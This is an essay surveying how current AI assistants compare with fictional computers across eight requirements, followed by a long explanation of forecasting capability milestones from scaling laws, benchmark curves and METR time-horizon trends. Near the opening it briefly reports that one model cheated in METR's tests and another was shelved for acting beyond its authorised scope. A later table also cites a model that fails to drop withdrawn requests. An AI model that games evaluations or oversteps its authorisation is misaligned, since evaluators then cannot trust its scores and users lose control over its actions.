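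More serious breaches have occurred in text, such as the leaked access key in OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company loses money by holding back a finished model, so the decision is fairly strong evidence that the problem was real, though it doesn't show how often the model overstepped.

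Present assistants do not meet this requirement. An assistant that breaks its own user's limits fails, however well it resists instructions from strangers. Resisting those instructions is a different skill, so a milestone should include a separate rate for it.

### The physical world

A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *WLA³* (2026) tested one on six tasks with a real robot, after moving the objects or changing the lighting or background. The policy succeeded 81.9% of the time, about 16 percentage points better than an established policy. But the researchers had trained both policies on demonstrations of the same six tasks on the same robot.

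Making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen is harder than that. Suppose it takes five steps, such as finding the kettle, filling it and pouring the water, and the robot manages each one 81.9% of the time. If it can't recover from a mistake, it will succeed on about 37% of attempts. This assumes it has practised every step.

Robot policies meant for general use perform much worse when conditions change. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulation, the developers' own policy completed 53.9% of tabletop tasks under conditions like those it was trained in and 34.3% under altered ones. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) says that such policies still struggle in ordinary surroundings, where camera angle, table height and the wording of instructions vary.

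The tasks for a proper test already exist, at least in simulation. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) provides 365 household tasks and 2,500 kitchens, and was built because it was hard to tell how close robots were to doing everyday chores. An examiner could draw tasks from it and repeat a sample in real homes. On present evidence, the requirement is not met.

### Where present systems are ahead

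No one in the eight scenes asks an assistant to write an essay, repair a program or prove a theorem. Scores on FrontierMath and GDPval suggest that these are among the tasks present systems do best. Fable 5.1 scored 67% on AA-Omniscience, which covers more fields than any one specialist could.

Fiction writers expected little of what present assistants can do. In *Her*, Theodore earns his living by writing personal letters for strangers, even though anyone in his world can install an AI assistant like Samantha. A present chatbot could draft those letters in seconds, though perhaps not as well as he does.

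Any percentage for how close assistants are to the computers of fiction would depend mostly on which requirements are listed. If each requirement met counts as one point and each one partly met as half a point, the verdicts above add up to two points out of eight, or 25%. Adding general knowledge, writing, programming and mathematics to the list, and counting all four as met, raises the same assistants' score to 50%.

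The OECD avoids this by keeping nine separate scales, including language, social interaction and manipulation. It rated GPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction, and such models at level 3 for language. In problem solving, it found that language models could take on problems in everyday wording, a level 3 ability, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could solve reliably. The levels need updating, but separate scales are still a good idea. In Stone's article, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says that because machine abilities develop so unevenly, there may never be a moment when AI crosses the threshold of general intelligence.

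### What the commentators are comparing

Andrés Guadamuz, a legal scholar who writes the blog TechnoLlama, thinks most AI on screen is less useful than any frontier model of 2026. His examples include the ship's computers in *Star Trek* and the one in *Project Hail Mary*. He attributes this partly to a failure of imagination and partly to the needs of the plot, since a computer that could work out how to beat the Borg would leave the crew with nothing to do.

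Guadamuz's argument rests mainly on the second requirement, answering questions, and on the reasoning and broad knowledge that go with it. He is largely right about these, but he doesn't compare present assistants with the Enterprise computer in other respects. The computer also runs a starship and makes drinks, and as far as the audience can tell, it seldom gives a wrong answer with confidence.

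Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Stone that present tools share little more than a name with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction. "There's no 'I' inside of this," she says of chatbots. Her claim concerns consciousness and feeling, which the eight requirements leave out, so an assistant could pass all eight tests without proving her wrong. The title of her university's summary, *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (UW Tech Policy Lab, 2026), is easy to mistake for a judgement of what the tools can do.

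Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, told Big Think that the *Star Trek* computer "should actually be the standard". He points out that nobody on the Enterprise has to learn how to phrase a request, and says users shouldn't put up with a system that hallucinates 15% of the time. He bases his case on the first two requirements, understanding ordinary speech and giving correct answers.

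The interview dates from about early 2025, and voice assistants have improved enormously since, but part of his complaint still holds. Rabanser and colleagues found in 2026 that many models did worse when the same request was reworded, and Fable 5.1 gives wrong answers to about 24% of the questions on a deliberately difficult test. Of the three positions, his is the easiest to turn into a milestone, because both halves of it can be measured as rates. However, the *Star Trek* computer can't be used to set the pass mark, because its performance is scripted.

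Guadamuz and Marcus disagree less than they appear to, because the same computer can have less knowledge than a 2026 model and still be more dependable.

| Requirement | Evidence | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Natural spoken conversation | GPT-Live completes 84.7% of simulated customer-service calls, but starts talking in 28 of 30 pauses on its server's clock (*Joi-Bench-Task*, *InteractionBench*) | September–October 2026 | Partly met |
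| 2. Correct answers, and admitting ignorance | The most accurate model gets 67% right and about 24% wrong, and declines about 9% (Artificial Analysis) | September 2026 | Partly met |
| 3. Errands across other people's software | High scores inside one company's systems; 20.6% of long desktop workflows in OSWorld 2.0 | 2026 | Partly met |
| 4. Memory of the user over months | Tests use prepared histories (*Beyond a Million Tokens*, *From Recall to Forgetting*) | October 2025–April 2026 | Not measured over real months |
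| 5. Acting unasked at the right moment | Experts accept 73% of the best model's responses (*HALO*) | October 2026 | Partly met |
| 6. Finishing long projects unsupervised | The best agent completes 16.1% of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index | July 2026 | Not met |
| 7. Keeping to what it was authorised to do, and ignoring strangers' instructions | GPT-Live drops a withdrawn request in 8 of 20 cases (*Joi-Bench-Task*); OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September–November 2026 | Not met |
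| 8. Acting in the physical world | 81.9% on six tasks that the robot had practised (*WLA³*); 34.3% in simulation under changed conditions (*X2Real*) | September 2026 | Not met |

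## Turning a scaling trend into a dated forecast

Present assistants don't fully meet any of the eight requirements drawn from fiction. There are two main ways to predict when one will. One starts from training compute and takes four steps:

1. Compute to loss: a scaling law predicts the loss of a larger model.
2. Loss to score: a second curve predicts how a model with that loss will do on a benchmark.
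3. Score to milestone: the forecaster works out how likely that score makes a pass.
4. Compute to date: the forecaster estimates when somebody will train a model that large.

The other method leaves out compute and extrapolates a past trend over time. It is simpler, but it doesn't show whether larger training runs caused the trend.

### Compute to loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted their losses with

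L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.
- E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.
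- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the data, along with E.

Training compute in FLOP is roughly 6 × N × D.

The original estimates were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The original team has confirmed that its fitting software stopped too early.

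Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their analysis, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Suppose a developer has ten times as much compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute as C^((α − β)/(α + β)). Because α and β are nearly equal, the ratio hardly changes, so parameters and tokens should each grow by a factor of √10 (about 3.16), to 221 billion and 4.4 trillion respectively.

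| Constants | Lowest possible loss | Chinchilla | Ten times more compute | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 1.921 | 1.854 | 0.067 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 1.974 | 1.921 | 0.053 |

Most of the loss is unavoidable, and a fall of 0.053 shrinks the part that training can remove by a third. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's typical probability for the correct next token rises only from 13.9% to 14.6%.

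The two sets of constants give losses for Chinchilla that differ by 0.053, which is as much as the replication's constants predict loss will fall with ten times more compute. A developer can avoid that error by starting from a measured loss and using the formula only to predict the change. The loss also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results on another collection of web pages and got a minimum loss of about 1.87. Its constants imply a fall of 0.052 for the same tenfold increase, so the predicted change in loss may carry over between collections better than the loss itself.

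The split of compute between model size and training text also matters. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about as much compute as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. With the replication's constants, the formula gives it a loss of 2.000. Its poor split raised the loss by about half as much as ten times more compute would lower it. Developers had been following Kaplan's 2020 laws, under which the best use of ten times more compute was a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times more text.

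Forecasts from scaling trends become less accurate the further they extrapolate. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that projections from very small models differed from projections from larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller runs in the original data and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute widened. Emphasising this weakness helps the paper's case for a rival formula, but the finding is consistent with the original team's warning.

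Outsiders can rarely check this step for current models, because companies seldom publish the losses. According to TheZvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI shared in November 2026 how its pre-training perplexity had improved over time and called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity is e^L, so the replication's example corresponds to a fall in perplexity from 7.2 to 6.8.

### Loss to benchmark score

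Most forecasters assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve. Scores stay near chance for weak models, climb as models improve, and level off near the maximum. On a logistic curve, the most common kind, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same number. If that number is 4, a model that scores 50% (odds of 1 to 1) would reach 80% (4 to 1) with ten times more compute and 94% (16 to 1) with a hundred times more.

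The lower part of the curve gives little information about the rest. Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, faced this problem when he tried to predict how well GPT-3's successors would perform. OpenAI had published benchmark results for eight models of different sizes. All eight had trained on the same amount of text, which was more than was efficient for the smaller ones, so he plotted their scores against loss instead of size. He then used Kaplan's scaling laws to estimate how much compute a lower loss would take.

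Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves because he had too few points beyond the bend to choose between them. He thought the straight lines would be too optimistic above 90%, while the S-shaped curves were more likely to be too pessimistic. He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least about 1,000 times more compute, and more likely than not no more than 100,000 to a million times more. Switching between two sets of constants from Kaplan's paper changed his compute estimates by a factor of two to five, which he treated as the minimum uncertainty. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues revised the scaling laws he had used.

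Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) measured the error in such forecasts by back-testing. It collected results for models of 36 sizes, fitted an S-shaped curve to the weaker models' results, and checked the curve's predictions for the stronger ones. For average scores on two large collections of tasks, BIG-Bench and MMLU, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points. The error grew for larger increases in compute, and the method worked badly when all the models used to fit the curve had low scores.

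Developers often train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Gadre and colleagues (2024) studied this complication in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They accurately predicted the average error of two larger models from experiments with 20 times less compute, but their predictions for individual tasks were less accurate. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, compared about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but otherwise follow similar curves.

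Later tests give conflicting results on how well such methods work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that, after a suitable transformation, scores closely followed the expected linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula predicts accuracy from training compute without using loss. Both results could be right if the trend is regular when a developer keeps everything else the same, but irregular across models from different experiments.

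Average loss may also be the wrong thing to measure. A model can get much better at predicting numbers while its average loss over all text hardly changes. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict scores from the losses on individual tokens, and reports that it did 44% better than logistic curves on average across 66 tasks. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) instead uses the loss on the benchmark's own questions. This probably makes the prediction more relevant to that benchmark, but forecasters have to refit the curve for every new one.

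### Sudden jumps in a single ability

Scoring rules can make steady progress look sudden, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for arithmetic. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer, each digit independently has the same chance of being right, and only a perfect answer counts. The chance of a perfect answer is then the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the fifth power.

| Model | Each digit right | Whole answer right |
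|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 50% | 3% |
| Second | 70% | 17% |
| Third | 90% | 59% |
| Largest | 97% | 86% |

Someone who saw only the last column for the two smallest models might conclude that arithmetic was far off. The per-digit score would have been a better guide. But the jump still matters to a user, because an invoice with four correct digits out of five is wrong. A forecaster should extrapolate the smoother measure, then convert it into the score that the milestone uses.

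The way researchers average tasks can also create a jump in the overall score. OpenAI's average for GPT-3 rose sharply at the largest model size. Finnveden noticed that arithmetic had ten benchmarks, compared with about four and a half for a typical category, so the sudden improvement in arithmetic dominated the average. Most of the acceleration disappeared when he gave each category equal weight.

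Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. A model might raise its probability for the correct answer from 20% to 30%, but raise its probability for one wrong answer from 25% to 35%. It still gets no credit because the wrong answer remains more likely. In Epoch AI's back-tests, prediction errors were below 10% on more than half of the individual tasks but much larger on a few, particularly multiple-choice tasks. Averages over many tasks are easier to predict because some of these errors cancel out.

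Assistant milestones pose a problem for forecasts based on scaling trends. These forecasts are better suited to "scores 80% on a broad collection of questions" than to "books a family holiday", which depends on several particular abilities at once.

### Score to milestone, and compute to date

A dated forecast has to convert the predicted score into a probability of passing the milestone. Suppose the curve predicts 85% and the milestone requires 92%. If the forecast errors follow a normal distribution and their average size is 6 points, the chance of passing is about 18%. The milestone may also specify a harness, a thinking setting or a number of attempts, none of which appears in the Chinchilla formula.

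According to *Item Response Scaling Laws*, performance on a whole benchmark improves as a power law with more attempts. This is slower than the exponential improvement on a single question, because some questions are extremely hard. A forecast from one attempt to a hundred will be too optimistic unless it accounts for those questions.

The next example uses made-up numbers to forecast when a model will reach a milestone. The best model today scores 50%, and the milestone requires 92%. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4, and the compute used for the largest training runs grows fourfold each year.

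| Assumptions | Extra compute needed | Time until the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 58 times | 2.9 years |
| The odds multiply by 3 instead of 4 | 167 times | 3.7 years |
| Broken tasks limit the score to 95% | 247 times | 4.0 years |
| Compute only doubles each year | 58 times | 5.9 years |
| All three changes together | About 1,050 times | 10 years |

None of these changes is extreme, but together they move the date by seven years. A forecaster should therefore vary the assumptions together and publish a range of dates with probabilities. Epoch AI's projection did this for compute but not for dates. It suggested that models could exceed human-level performance on BIG-Bench at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with about a 90% chance by 5 × 10^26. If compute grows fourfold each year, the gap between those figures is about a year and a half.

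The growth of compute is hard to predict. When Finnveden wrote in 2020, the amount of computation a dollar could buy had grown tenfold every three to four years over the previous four or five decades, but only tenfold in total over the most recent 12 years. For a developer with a fixed budget, the next tenfold increase could be three to 12 years away. The pace of scaling also depends on whether developers raise their budgets, as they have done enormously since 2020, and whether they run short of training text.

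Better algorithms can bring the date forward. Finnveden thought that architectures or training methods might become ten to a hundred times more efficient within five years. A forecast that leaves out such gains will usually predict too late a date, but including them requires forecasting algorithmic progress as well as compute.

### Extending a trend along the calendar

Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. METR's time horizon avoids this by putting all models from GPT-2 onwards on one scale, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) explains.

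If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the forecast is

horizon after t days = present horizon × 2^(t/T)

where T is the doubling time in days. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The choice of starting year therefore more than halves the doubling time.

The recent rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. A slowdown is plausible because reinforcement learning becomes harder to scale up as its share grows. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that part by ten while raising the total by only 9%. If it already uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. The timing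 is uncertain, because better methods could make up for slower growth in compute.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, another trend of this kind, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can continue after some of them saturate. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 and estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that continues, the best model in September 2027 will score about 181. However, a score on the index doesn't correspond to any particular task, so to predict a milestone, the forecaster still has to find out how scores relate to success on, for example, freelance projects.

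A trend can also speed up for reasons other than compute. In November 2026, METR reported on its 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research, and the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times faster than before on the company's own version of the index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributes most of it to the use of AI in research. A forecast based only on planned compute growth, or on a straight line through the earlier scores, would have missed the acceleration.

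Forecasters who extended another trend failed to predict a jump in 2026. Using data up to April, they predicted that models working without written reasoning would reach a 50% horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the new model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra almost saturated the tests, but even the low end of its wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

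### Three doubling times, one year later

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on METR's enlarged set of tasks. Forecasts that start from this figure differ widely depending on which of METR's three doubling times they use.

| Doubling time | After 2½ months | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 7 hours | 19 hours |
| 131 days | 8 hours | 37 hours |
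| 89 days | 10 hours | 92 hours |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January from much the same data. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Since recent progress might have been faster, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Giving a median and percentiles is a sensible way to handle several plausible rates, because it shows how likely the forecaster thinks each part of the range is.

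Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval of about 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is above all three predictions in the table, which might suggest that even the 89-day rate was too slow, but the interval includes all three. Lee (2026) argued in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration could therefore be a statistical artefact.

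The one-year predictions were even harder to test, because all three exceed 16 hours, the most METR trusted that set of tasks to measure. In March 2026 the set contained no task longer than 30 hours. A result of "more than 16 hours" in November 2026 would have been consistent with all three rates.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 110 days.

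METR plots each model at its release date, and Astra came out in early September, when the three rates predicted about 15, 24 and 48 hours. If a working week means 40 hours, the result is closest to the 89-day rate's prediction of 48 hours, although it would be closest to the 131-day rate's prediction of 37 hours if November were the date that counted. A forecaster who hadn't specified the date could claim either result. The comparison is also imprecise because the new set contains different tasks, and Opus 4.5 might not score 320 minutes on it.

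### Tests that could separate the rates

Longer tasks alone are not enough to confirm a forecast. METR said in March that its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. With that error, a measurement after one year could distinguish 19 hours from 92, but 37 hours would be compatible with both.

Waiting would make the two trends easier to tell apart. After about 18 months, the 131-day doubling time predicts 100 hours and the 89-day doubling time predicts 400, so their ranges would no longer overlap even with a factor-of-two error in each. The examiner would need tasks that take a person ten working weeks, and would have to pay several people to do each one to get reliable human times.

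Adding tasks to METR's set of about 230 would also help. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, a set of about 530 would separate 37 hours from 92 after one year, and a set of about 1,100 would separate all three rates. This assumes that the new tasks have suitable lengths and that the error comes mainly from having too few tasks.

An easier test uses the 80% horizon, which is still short enough to measure with METR's original tasks. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon on those tasks was 27 minutes. If it grows at one of the same three rates, it should reach about 1.6, 3.1 or 7.7 hours after a year. The examiner could count a result below 2¼ hours as support for the slowest rate, 2¼ to 5 hours as support for the middle rate, and above 5 hours as support for the fastest.

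The examiner must choose the curve and the tasks before looking at the result, and should use the same ones to calculate the starting figure. METR found that reasonable alternative curves could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, enough to move a result from one band to the next. The examiner would also do well to check whether the 80% horizon has grown as fast as the 50% horizon in the past. If it hasn't, the test compares the wrong rates.

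Data from real work can help test whether any of these rates applies outside benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But even the 196-day rate predicts slightly more than one doubling in that time, so these figures don't show which rate is right.

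A benchmark horizon can greatly overstate the length of task that agents complete in real work. Agents succeeded on slightly less than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks a month before METR reported horizons of about a working week. Naam's criticism of METR's chart also applies to growth, because the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time at OpenAI rose far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations predict. However, four months is a short period, and the kinds of task that researchers give to agents may have changed. Repeating the measurement on a fixed sample of past tasks would remove the effect of any such change.

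METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300.

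This measure could keep rising long after models have passed every fixed task, so it is a good candidate for distinguishing fast progress from slow. But it can't yet give a meaningful doubling time, because the results come from a single contest, METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and older models such as GPT-5 made no real progress. A forecaster could start with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the first models with useful scores, and predict now what their successors will achieve within the same $10,000 limit.

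## Deciding beforehand what would confirm or disconfirm scaling

Even when a forecast comes true, people can disagree about why, with a supporter of scaling crediting compute and a sceptic crediting better software. They can avoid much of this argument by agreeing how to interpret the result before they see it. But they first have to decide which claim they are testing, because "scaling works" can mean at least four things.

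| Claim | Outcome for it | Outcome against it | Neutral outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss claim: loss keeps falling as compute grows | A model with ten times more compute reaches the loss that researchers predicted from smaller models | Its loss is clearly higher than predicted, and the training run had no faults | A company cancels its next large run to save money |
| Ability claim: useful abilities follow predictably | The larger model's score on a named task is close to the one that researchers predicted before training it | Loss falls as predicted, but the score hardly changes | The score rises after the developer also switches to a better harness |
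| Date claim: a stated competence arrives by a stated date | An assistant passes the family-trip milestone by 31 December 2027 | Developers train models as large as the forecast assumed, but none passes in time | Nobody trains a model that large before the deadline |
| Sufficiency claim: present methods are enough, without new ideas | A system passes using only methods on a list that the judges closed years earlier | Those methods keep failing as compute grows, and then a new method passes with no more compute | A system passes, but the judges can't agree whether one of its methods is new |

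One claim can be true while another is false. For example, an assistant could pass the family-trip milestone on time because of a better harness, even if larger models had stopped improving. Present methods could also be enough but take until 2040.

### Which claims could turn out false

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide the scaling hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. The weak version is the loss claim, stated as a power law in which each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage. Measurements could refute it, for example by showing that the loss stops falling as compute grows. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak version uninteresting on its own, since people care about scaling laws because of what the models can do.

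According to the strong version of the scaling hypothesis, new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute this, because unpredictability is part of the claim. If a larger model shows no new ability, a supporter can say that one will appear in the next model, or that this model has one nobody has tested for.

The loss claim needs more careful wording. Its reported exponents, between −0.07 and −0.35, would mean that ten times more compute lowers the loss by 15% to 55%. For a model like Chinchilla, the replicated formula implies that total loss falls by less than 3%, but only because most of that loss is unavoidable. A test should therefore subtract the unavoidable loss first. Researchers can only estimate this loss, so they should fix their estimate in advance. Otherwise a supporter could explain away a disappointing result by raising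 the estimate.

"Uninteresting" also seems too harsh. Benchmark scores have generally risen as loss fell, so if loss stopped falling, people would have much less reason to expect better assistants from larger models. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves cite research in which a language model built an internal representation of an Othello board and used it to choose moves. They take this as a sign that a model can sometimes learn about the world that produced its data by learning to predict that data.

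Naming the abilities and dates in advance answers most of their objection to the strong version, and they themselves recommend predicting exact abilities. The forecast "A model with ten times more compute will complete 40% of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows by the end of 2027" can turn out to be false. But if it does, a supporter can still say that scaling works and the date was too early. A failed forecast counts against the general hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made it likely, so supporters also need to state how likely the forecast is if the hypothesis is true.

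Naming an ability doesn't ensure that a test measures it. Commentators credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 with an IQ of 100. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call such scores effectively meaningless because nobody has shown that IQ tests measure the same thing in a language model as in a person. They recommend that researchers register their predictions and methods in advance and use several scoring rules, so that a sudden jump in scores can't come from the scoring rule alone.

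### How much a result should change anyone's mind

A result's strength as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if scaling is right, divided by its probability under a rival explanation. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The same calculation applies when a judge decides whether a pass was earned.

Suppose a judge starts with even odds between scaling and a rival explanation. She thinks an assistant has an 80% chance of passing a milestone if scaling is right, and a 60% chance if the rival is right. A pass multiplies the odds in favor of scaling by 80/60, which raises her belief in it from 50% to 57%. A miss multiplies the odds by 20/40, which lowers her belief from 50% to 33%. The miss is stronger evidence because both explanations made a pass likely.

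Five such passes would raise her belief to 81% if they were independent, but they rarely are, because a good model often passes several milestones for the same reason.

The choice of rival matters as much as the choice of milestone. In the next table, the judge always starts with even odds between scaling and the rival, and gives scaling an 80% chance of producing a pass. The rivals' chances are made up.

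| Rival explanation | Chance of a pass under the rival | Belief in scaling after a pass | Belief in scaling after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models have stopped improving | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Larger models still improve, but more slowly | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Better algorithms are responsible for the progress | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Passing a milestone is strong evidence against the view that progress has stopped, but it is no evidence against people who expected the same result for a reason other than scaling. Much of the current dispute about scaling is with these people.

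### What else could explain a pass

An assistant may reach a milestone through a better algorithm, more reinforcement learning, longer thinking or a better harness, and often through several of these at once. GPT-5 is the best-known example. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, yet it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

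Epoch AI attributes this to new methods of post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. Developers had typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The new methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. As an illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million and get an equally capable model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

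Benchmark results show how much the new methods could achieve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 points a year. GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. GPT-4.5 used about ten times more pre-training compute than GPT-4 and gained 0.49 points. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and gained another 0.56. Some of that gain came from thinking time, because GPT-5 was scored at its high thinking setting.

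This is good evidence that a better assistant doesn't always need a larger training run. It is weaker evidence against compute as a cause of progress, because the comparison counts only the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If those experiments produced the new methods, compute contributed indirectly to GPT-5. A supporter of scaling can reasonably argue this, but only if they said beforehand that "compute" includes experiments.

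Estimates of algorithmic progress vary too widely to show how much algorithms have contributed to AI progress. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same loss. A 2024 paper led by Anson Ho estimated a 22,000-fold improvement for language models between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that figure by removing innovations from a small model one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but together the innovations made the model only 7.9 times more efficient. After adding other innovations from the literature, they put the total for small models at under 100-fold.

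| Estimate for 2012–2023 | Total gain | Gain per year | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models (Gundlach and colleagues) | Under 100 times | Under 1.5 times | Under 3.5 times |
| The 2024 estimate | 22,000 times | 2.5 times | 15 times |

A retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives an even higher rate, tripling every year, and says an earlier forecast assumed only 30% a year.

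Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by showing that some innovations help more at larger scale. Language models before 2017 mostly used a network called an LSTM, and later ones use the Transformer. In their experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, almost all of it from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training text. The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

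If this is right, nobody can divide progress neatly between compute and algorithms, because the Transformer would have helped much less without the growth in compute, and an LSTM would have gained much less from the extra compute.

Reinforcement learning is harder to extrapolate than pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve, in which performance levels off. Other researchers fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so performance has no ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested both and found that both fit the existing data almost perfectly. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

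Two formulas that fit the data equally well but disagree about whether progress will stop are worth testing against each other. Doubling the compute is not enough to tell them apart, however. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this kind of training could grow tenfold every four months, or double about every five weeks. A useful forecast would have to reach much further ahead than the range in which either formula has proved reliable.

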